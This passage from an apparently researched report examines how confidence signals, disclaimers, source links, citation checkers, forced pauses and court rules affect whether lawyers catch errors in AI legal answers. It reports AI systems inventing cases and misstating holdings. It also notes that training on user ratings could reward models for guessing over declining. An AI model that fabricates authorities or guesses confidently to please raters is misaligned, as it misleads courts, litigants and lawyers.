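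Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. Long explanations, with a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, raised confidence more than short ones, with a median of 24 to 34 words, and short ones raised it more than a bare statement of the answer. The area under the curve, which measures how well people distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lawyers may make the same mistake when they find a detailed memorandum more convincing than a short one, though the experiment didn't test legal memoranda.

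Hedges did change people's estimates. People were least confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure" and most confident with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. From the ratings they had already collected, they kept only those where the two happened to match. In these, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

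The matched wording didn't help people choose better answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants picked the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to choose a better one. A lawyer who doubts an answer can look up the law, but a self-represented litigant may have no way to resolve the doubt.

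### Saying "I'm not sure"

In the best-known early experiment on hedging, *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. For the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

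First-person hedging raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedging raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. The table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong, and shows how often people without AI answered the same questions correctly.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
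|---|---|---|
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge made people reject 8.4 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 3.0 points more of the right ones. An impersonal hedge made people reject 15.2 points more of the wrong answers and 11.7 points more of the right ones. Even with a hedge, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. People without AI did better on the questions it got wrong than any group that had it.

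Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording of a hedge matters, but their evidence is fairly weak because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The first-person group did better partly because it also rejected more of the wrong answers that had no hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people more wary of the rest, but these breakdowns were exploratory and the difference may be due to chance.

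Hedges also prompted some people to check the AI's answer, as a lawyer should when an answer is doubtful. In the first-person group, the share who said they had based their answer on their own web search rose from 23.0% when the AI's answer was unhedged to 34.1% when it was hedged. But people in this group were also less keen to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

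### Do standing warnings work?

Major chatbots carry a general notice that their answers can be wrong and need checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) call such warnings ubiquitous and observe that users often accept wrong answers anyway. The warnings may still help, since people might accept even more wrong answers without them.

Chatbots also usually suggest seeing a lawyer when they answer legal questions. That suggestion doesn't tell users which part of the answer might be wrong, and it's little help to someone who can't afford a lawyer.

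*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for disclaimers. The study gave 400 people two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. LSAT reasoning questions require no knowledge of law. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. One group saw the advice unchanged. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the explanation.

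Bo and colleagues considered only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio can mislead unless it is read alongside the two rates. Someone who follows 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice scores 2, while someone who follows 30% and 10% scores 3 despite rejecting most of the right advice.

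Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio on the LSAT questions, and it did so by improving both rates. Highlighting and leaving out the answer made people reject more wrong advice, but they seemed to reject more right advice too. None of the three improved the ratio on the jars.

The same warning appeared on every answer, so it is surprising that it seemed to help people tell right advice from wrong. It might have made them reread the question, or the result may be due to chance. Even if none of the interventions worked, testing three of them on two tasks would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time, assuming independent tests. The disclaimer group's final LSAT accuracy also did not differ significantly from that of the group with no intervention.

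Some other evidence supports disclaimers. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which disclaimers reduced students' over-reliance on wrong guidance, and Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers reduced excessive trust. But the warnings in the Princeton thesis, which used a legal scenario, had no clear effect on trust, and the thesis didn't measure whether they made people reject wrong advice in particular.

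Any effect of a disclaimer may also wear off. Bo and colleagues' participants saw it on only four answers, while a lawyer who uses a chatbot every day will see it thousands of times. The researchers expect people to learn to ignore disclaimers, and suggest that they may work best for new or occasional users. Those users would include many self-represented litigants, but not the lawyers who use AI most.

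People may also dismiss a warning as legal boilerplate. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, most thought it had struggled with the question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who sees a warning on a legal answer that way has little reason to doubt that particular answer.

### Marking the uncertain parts

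A legal answer may contain only one wrong claim among 20. A single warning doesn't show readers which one it is, so researchers have tried marking uncertainty in smaller parts of the text.

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. All participants could open the answer's links or search the web.

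| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 48.3% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 44.9% |
| Each step of the argument | 82.0% | 48.1% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 42.7% |

Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, a significant increase. Participants accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones, so if anything the shading made over-reliance worse. The unshaded words may have looked more certain by comparison, but the experiment didn't test why agreement rose.

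The step-by-step diagram had no clear effect on agreement, but it made people check less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, versus 55.7% in the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, versus 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people were relying on the model's assessment of itself instead of checking independently.

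Final accuracy was similar in all four groups, between 61.7% and 65.7%. Checking less therefore did no measurable harm, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking hadn't helped much. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and got half the answers wrong. In legal work, where a search can quickly show that a case doesn't exist, a display that discourages searching could do more harm. The three displays also looked very different, so the results may be due as much to the design of a diagram or heat map as to the level of detail.

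A more basic problem with word-level probabilities is that they measure how likely each word was to come next, not whether the claim is true. A model might assign similar probabilities to "the court held" and "the court ruled", which mean the same to the reader, and then produce a false case name with high probability. Shading low-probability words would draw attention to the harmless verb and away from the invented case.

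Telling people what to check and why seems to work better than colouring words. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that ranks the doubtful claims in a long text, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people each reviewed one text with this tool and another with plain labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. The texts were biographies and accounts of events or scientific ideas, and participants could make only five checks per text.

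U-Lens helped participants find what to check more than it helped them interpret what they found. With it, they wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the plain labels, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged whether the claims were correct with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 62.5% with the plain labels, but this difference was not significant in such a small study.

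Six participants worried that following the tool's suggestions fragmented their reading or drew their attention away from unmarked text. This is a serious drawback for legal research because the tool can't mark a controlling case that the answer never mentions.

### What does "85% confident" mean?

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 77% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a legal matter. Only health advice scored higher, at 79%. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer.

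Users may not agree on what a confidence score means. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

For a memorandum with 20 citations, "85% confident" could mean an 85% chance that all 20 are sound, or it could mean that about three are wrong. A lawyer who takes the score to mean that somebody has already verified the citations will check none of them. A developer could avoid some of this confusion by stating exactly what the number refers to.

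Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The answers came with signs of high or low confidence, a list of sources, or neither, regardless of whether they were correct.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. This difference of about 0.15 points is small, but it was as large as the difference between their ratings of right and wrong answers. The effect of the confidence marking did not depend significantly on whether the answer was right, so a high score seems to have made wrong answers more believable too.

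The differences between types of indicator disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. This matters little, because people don't need a confidence score for an answer they already know is wrong. But their trust fell further after the reveal if the answer had carried a high score, which gives developers a reason to keep scores cautious. The study recorded people's opinions about one screenshot, not what they would do with the advice, so it can't show how many wrong answers a score would lead them to reject.

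### Refusing to answer

When a model declines to answer, the user cannot accept a wrong answer from it. But the user also misses any right answer it would have given, and people dislike refusals.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 general questions each, a few of them on law. Some participants received only right and wrong answers, while others also saw two or four refusals. On a five-point scale, people were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones but still preferred them to refusals by roughly one and a half points.

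When there were only two refusals, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. Participants had nothing at stake, and a litigant fined for citing an invented case would presumably have preferred a refusal. But users often rate an answer before they learn how it will affect them. A company that trained its models on those ratings would be rewarding guesses, as the accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise do.

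Refusals also didn't change how people judged the other answers. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. This suggests that occasional refusals don't falsely reassure people that the system is sure of the answers it does give. But participants also gave the system no credit for its caution, although it would deserve some if it refused only when it was unsure.

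### Why a signal depends on the model's calibration

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers were right. We can use the results to estimate how much better hedges would work if the model placed them well. Suppose a tool gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and each first-person hedge has the same effect as in the experiment, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0 points.

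| Placement of hedges | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, on half of all answers | 5 | 45 | 0.42 | 1.35 |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 8 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random hedges lead people to reject about three right answers for every wrong one they catch. With the same wording and readers, well-placed hedges lead people to catch two or three wrong answers for every right one they reject. Users might also learn to take informative hedges more seriously, which would increase the benefit. A model that is confident about everything never hedges, so its users don't get this help.

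Current models fall between these cases. The models Steyvers and colleagues tested had internal confidence that was clearly informative, but far from perfect. Putting that confidence into words is also difficult. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to represent their uncertainty, and Liu and Cohan found that newer models still attach much the same confidence to different hedging phrases, although larger models have several distinct levels of confidence within that narrow range. A simple scheme with two or three levels may therefore be more realistic than expecting "probably" and "likely" to mean different things.

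A model whose confidence is well calibrated on general questions may not be well calibrated on legal ones. The systems that John and colleagues tested sometimes gave a wrong verdict with almost complete certainty. A model that has thoroughly learned a repealed rule can give the same wrong answer consistently and with high confidence, and displaying that confidence accurately will make the error look safer.

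As models improve, a larger share of even a good system's warnings will be false alarms. A system might flag 90% of false citations and 5% of genuine ones. If 25 citations in 100 are false, it will flag about 26, and 86% of those flags will be correct. If only two are false, it will flag about seven, and only 27% of the flags will be correct. Parasuraman and Riley's work on alarms suggests that people may then start to ignore the flags. That would be a mistake here, because checking those seven citations would usually expose both false ones, with a small fraction of the work of checking all 100.

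## Do linked sources, citation checkers and forced pauses catch errors?

A confidence score can help people decide which answers to doubt, but they still have to check those answers. Links to sources make checking faster, because a lawyer can open a cited opinion with one click instead of searching for it. Links don't catch errors when nobody opens them, or when the reader doesn't notice that a real source doesn't support the claim.

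### Do people open the links?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of source links in an experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers let participants open the links but asked them not to search the web themselves.

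| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

With links alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Few of the confidence signals did both. Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Legal research tools usually give an explanation and links together. With that combination, people caught hardly more wrong answers than with only a yes or no.

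Participants opened a link for only 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages, yet people who opened one rejected a wrong answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect who was more careful to begin with. A court opinion is much longer and harder to read than a page of population figures.

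Links can persuade people who never open them. Li and Aral showed some participants search answers with references, some working and others broken or invented. Both kinds raised trust by about the same amount. Ding and colleagues found that random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. When participants looked at the random links, the increase disappeared. They rated those answers 7.55 out of 10 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. That comparison rests on fewer than 193 answers, but it suggests that bad links mostly raise trust among people who don't inspect them.

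Neither experiment separately tested the most troublesome kind of link in legal work, a link to a real and relevant case that doesn't support the claim. Readers could spot most random links from the web address, but they couldn't detect this problem that way.

### Contradictions as a warning

Three of the 12 wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave its population as 213 million out of some 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers had not introduced the contradictions on purpose, so they can't rule out that those three questions were easier.

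Most people still accepted the contradictory answers. The lawyers in *Mata* also submitted the *Varghese* excerpt despite its contradictions. An AI answer can also misstate a holding without contradicting itself.

Users can try to expose contradictions by questioning the chatbot. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then repeated the questions using prompts that asked for sources or challenged the answer. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

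### How a citation checker works

Software can do some of the checking instead. Liu and colleagues built a checker in which an AI model works through a passage from a legal brief:

1. It extracts each citation, along with any quotation and the claim about what the court decided.
2. It looks up the citation in CourtListener and compares the case name.
3. It opens the opinion and searches for the quoted words and the cited page.
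4. It compares the opinion with the claim.
5. It records each item as correct, false or pending, and continues until it has settled them all or taken 30 steps.

To test it, the researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and put false citations into half of them. Some changes were tiny, such as replacing "falls within those carve-outs" with "resides within those exclusions" in a quotation. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong, and tested the checkers on 390 of the 1,300 items.

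They scored the checkers on three measures:

- recall = false passages flagged ÷ all false passages
- precision = false passages flagged ÷ all passages flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the catch rate from earlier, applied to software. Precision is the share of flags that are right. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. A flag counted as right if the flagged text contained the false text or fell within it.

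| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, with search tools | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

The researchers also connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to CourtListener. It has the best F1, but a lawyer might reasonably prefer GPT-5. F1 weights precision and recall equally, whereas a false alarm takes a lawyer a few minutes to check and a missed fake can lead to a sanction. Both models have successors by now, which may well do better.

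With search tools, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Part of this weakness comes from the database, since about a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In a review of errors on the simpler kinds of false citation, 36.7% of GPT-5's misses happened because it ran out of steps, often after repeating a search that had already failed. A full brief would be much harder to check, because the excerpts had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

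The checkers also found more than ten citation errors made by the people who wrote the old briefs. The scoring presumably counted these as false alarms, because the researchers hadn't planted them.

### False alarms when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were false, far more than in a typical brief. The next table shows estimated results if only 2% were false. The estimates count each flag as one citation and use each checker's benchmark rates for flagging false and genuine citations. For genuine citations, that rate is roughly 40% for GPT-5 and 6% for Claude Code.

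| Checker | False citations in 1,000 | False ones flagged | Genuine ones flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with search tools | 250 | 211 | 300 | 41% |
| GPT-5, with search tools | 20 | 17 | 392 | 4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 250 | 157 | 48 | 77% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 20 | 13 | 63 | 17% |

When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, as with warnings about uncertain answers. The estimates for genuine citations are probably too high, because a checker can flag a quotation and a holding from the same case separately.

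A citation checker can save work even if most of its flags are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 citations were false, a lawyer using Claude Code would look up the 76 it flagged and find 13 of the false ones. Looking up 76 at random, the lawyer would find one or two. With GPT-5, the lawyer would find 17 but would have to look up more than 400.

### Comparing a claim with the opinion

Checking a holding is the step that takes people longest. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this step alone by giving seven models the full opinion, so the models had nothing to look up. The researchers used AI to write 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The opinions supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half and didn't address the rest.

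The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly, though it may have had an advantage because it had helped to build the dataset. Five of the other six models reached at least 90%, and the sixth reached 81%. On average, the models mistook 4.3% of the claims that the court's opinion contradicted for supported ones, and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't address. Claims that the court had relied on a precedent it never cited were the hardest to classify.

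Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. One opinion upheld a conviction under a section of New York's traffic law without describing the offence. The section covers leaving the scene of an accident with injuries, and most models accepted a claim that the case involved that offence. The claim was true, but the opinion didn't state it. Filling gaps from general knowledge in this way would be dangerous if a lawyer cited a case for a rule that is good law but that the court never stated.

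Only eight of the 3,396 claims got a wrong verdict from all seven models, so checking with several models could catch more errors. This works better here than asking several chatbots the same legal question, because each model can read the opinion.

The two benchmarks suggest that the best models can compare a claim with an opinion fairly reliably, and that finding the opinion is often harder. Neither benchmark tests whether a model notices that a brief has left out a controlling case. CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law, so a checker that relies on it could pass an accurate citation to an overruled case.

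### Who has access to the opinions?

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service holds them all. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search. Free collections have gaps, especially for obscure cases, which newer models are more likely to cite.

These gaps cause false alarms. The benchmark's test set included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed many of the others elsewhere on the web. A self-represented litigant who relies on a weak checker and a free database may therefore delete a real case that helps them, whereas a lawyer with Westlaw could quickly check that the case exists.

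Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. Ontario's human rights tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Yet most of the Canadian decisions that Macintosh Zheng found on non-existent cases involved self-represented litigants. Free access makes it fair to expect people to check, but it evidently doesn't ensure that they do.

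### Trusting the checker

A flag prompts users to look at a citation, but a green tick implies that they don't need to, so an incorrect tick is likely to go unnoticed.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found this asymmetry in AI models that review software. They gave the models notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. A false note that a safety check was present made the models miss up to 19 percentage points more of the real security flaws. A false note that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models searched for the check and found it. The study of AI models reading code is only an analogy for lawyers reading briefs, but we would expect much the same of people based on complacency research.

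A citation checker can leave a lawyer worse off. Suppose she catches 70% of false citations by hand, then buys a checker with Claude Code's recall of 62.8% and stops checking the citations it passes. She would then catch fewer false citations than she did by hand. If she still caught a fifth of those the checker missed, she would catch slightly more than 70%. No published experiment seems to have measured how much lawyers reduce their own checking when they have such a tool.

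### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

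Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, the first group followed it 64% of the time and the second group 48%. The first group found the right ingredient in 8% of those cases and the second in 27%, but people who had no AI found it in 49%.

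Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57% against 56% for finding the ingredient). Forcing would be more useful where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as in a court filing.

People also tended to like the more effective designs less. Those who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong, and people found the forcing designs more complex. However, average ratings for wanting to use the system did not differ significantly, at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without. Forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more, though they may need the help least.

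Results with language models are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

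People asked to examine assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those asked to consider changes accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group asked no questions. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that either kind of question helps.

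Forced pauses may even make automation bias worse. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites as evidence a study by Ashktorab and colleagues, who tried to reduce the harm from hallucinations by making people read first, highlight text or form their own answer. Bo and colleagues tested making people work out the AI's answers to LSAT questions from its explanations. People relied more on their own judgment but took significantly longer.

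None of these experiments included lawyers. Buçinca and colleagues chose a task about food partly because experts such as judges are expensive and hard to recruit. The Minnesota trial varied when law students used AI, but it didn't include planted errors or require anyone to commit to an answer first.

Lawyers might benefit from a forced pause before the AI's answer appears, during which they list the cases they expect it to cite. They would then notice if the answer left out a leading case on their list, which neither a link nor a citation checker can ensure. The pause would do little for a tenant who has never heard of any of the cases.

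## Do court rules, penalties and training make people check?

Courts and bar associations can require people to check AI-assisted documents before filing them (a duty to verify) or to state that AI helped write them (a duty to disclose), and can punish those who don't. The two duties are easy to confuse, but a person can fulfil either one without fulfilling the other.

### Duties to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, sets a flexible standard. As Williams describes it, lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, and must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may draw on other people's expertise, and may check less if earlier testing gives them good reason to rely on the tool. A commentary in the National Law Review objects that a lawyer's experience with last week's version may not apply to today's,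 since the opinion itself calls generative AI "a rapidly moving target".

In New York, people who file court documents have the same duties whether or not they use AI. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules from June 1. It permits AI and advises against requiring people to disclose it, because those duties already apply. Judges may adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI to review the document carefully and ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Their signature certifies that they did so, whether or not they are lawyers. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, a bill in the state legislature would go further by requiring a separate affidavit that discloses the use of AI and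 certifies that a human has verified the text.

Florida's rule applies to every court filing, whether or not AI was used. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, explained that several local courts had adopted their own AI requirements and that it wanted a single standard. Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and local courts may no longer require their own AI disclosures or certificates.

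In Florida, signers vouch for a document's general merits only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the new clause on citations has no such qualification. A signer who sincerely believes an invented case is real has therefore still made a false statement, though judges can decide not to punish it. It is less clear whether a real case that the signer has misread counts as "accurately cited". A proposed Texas rule explicitly mentions quotations and holdings, according to Demir.

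### Three or four declarations

In December 2023, Canada's Federal Court issued a notice requiring any document with AI-generated content to disclose this in its first paragraph (Sookman, 2023). This was meant to make opponents look at the citations more carefully. In National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, Chief Justice Paul Crampton says that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared any AI use.

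Many filers had nothing to declare, but even if AI had generated part of only 1% of the filings, about 280 should have carried a declaration, and at most one in 70 of those did. Crampton told Schmitz (2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*) that more than half the room raise their hands when conference speakers ask who uses AI. Some of those lawyers may use it only for emails, but the share of AI-assisted filings was probably well above 1%.

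People have little reason to declare that they used AI, because doing so invites the other side to look for mistakes. If they stay silent, they will probably be found out only if their work contains a mistake. In *Hussein v. Canada*, the applicant's lawyer revealed that he had used Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration lawyers, only after the Federal Court could not locate several authorities and repeatedly asked him for them. The tool had invented two cases, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. The court ordered him to pay $100.

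Most Canadian courts require neither disclosure of AI use nor AI-specific checks. In *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) found that 167 had no AI policy for the people who appear before them and 19 required disclosure. He recommends that courts promise not to hold a disclosure against the person who makes it. That would remove one reason not to disclose AI use, but the court still wouldn't know whether anyone had checked the citations.

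Ontario instead requires a certificate that every case in a written argument is authentic. Macintosh Zheng points out that litigants who don't know that AI invents cases will sign it in good faith. Canada's Social Security Tribunal gives more practical help by telling people to search for each case in legal databases. It adds that a case they can't find may not exist, a possibility that didn't occur to Steven Schwartz in *Mata*.

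### *Fletcher* and the size of the penalty

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The appeal was about penalties a lower court had imposed on another lawyer at her firm. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) writes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

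The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered making everyone certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the proposal because it concluded that existing rules would deter misconduct. In *Fletcher*, Elrod still considers those rules well suited to such cases, but writes that the problem is "getting worse—not better". These views are compatible because a rule can let judges punish people without making them more careful.

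An earlier warning had not deterred Hersh. In June 2025, a magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly in another case, which Elrod does not link to AI. The judge declined to fine her but suggested that similar conduct in future would probably lead to a fine.

Some courts have imposed much heavier penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The court wanted a sanction strong enough to make the misuse of AI "unprofitable". In June 2026, another federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

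A lawyer weighing the risk will also consider how likely a penalty is. Macintosh Zheng (2026) reviewed 177 Canadian decisions about false citations and other misuse of AI, and found that 60 imposed no consequence. Orders for lawyers to pay costs ranged from $100 to $17,550. In a Delaware case from late 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

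Leniency towards people who admit an error encourages honesty, which saves courts a good deal of work. But it also makes it less risky to skip checking an AI's answer, because a lawyer can expect a smaller penalty if he confesses.

Penalties, however large, have no direct effect on people who believe that AI never invents cases, because they see no risk of being penalized. News of the fines may correct that belief, if it reaches them. Liu and colleagues warn that self-represented litigants who fear large sanctions and have no reliable way to verify citations may give up AI altogether, and would then lose its correct answers too.

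### Why rising counts don't settle the question

Elrod cites Charlotin's database, which then listed 239 cases involving American lawyers, as evidence that the problem is growing. The number has risen a great deal since, but AI use has grown too, so the count could have risen even if penalties were working.

The number of briefs with false citations can be a misleading measure of whether penalties make lawyers check. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, and 2% of them, or 200, contain false citations that nobody checked. The next year they file 40,000, and fear of penalties cuts the share to 1%. The number of bad briefs doubles to 400, even though the penalties halved the rate. The number could also fall without lawyers checking more, because better models produce fewer false citations for careless lawyers to miss.

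Stricter enforcement can also raise the count by itself, because judges who punish more false citations write more orders for Charlotin to find.

Lawyers' own accounts don't settle the question either. Canadian Lawyer's *Body of court rulings on AI-hallucinated materials offer few new insights* reports that the rulings have had only a limited impact on how some lawyers use AI, but those lawyers may be ignoring the rulings or may have been checking all along. For a better test, researchers could take random Florida filings from before and after June 15, 2026, look up every citation, and compare the change with that in a state whose rules stayed the same.

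### Four signatures in *Withers*

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city over legal fees, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases, four in the city's documents and two in Withers's. According to a June 8, 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, an out-of-state lawyer on each side wrote the documents and a local lawyer also signed them. None of the four had verified the cases, although under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a signature already certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law.

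The city's lead lawyer was a partner at a Texas firm that had recently acquired AI research software. The firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output independently. She told the court that the software's designer had built it for the places where the firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, and then contradicted herself when the judge expressed concern. She also argued that she had stated the law correctly, even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this, quoting the Alabama court's description of such an outcome as "a stroke of pure luck".

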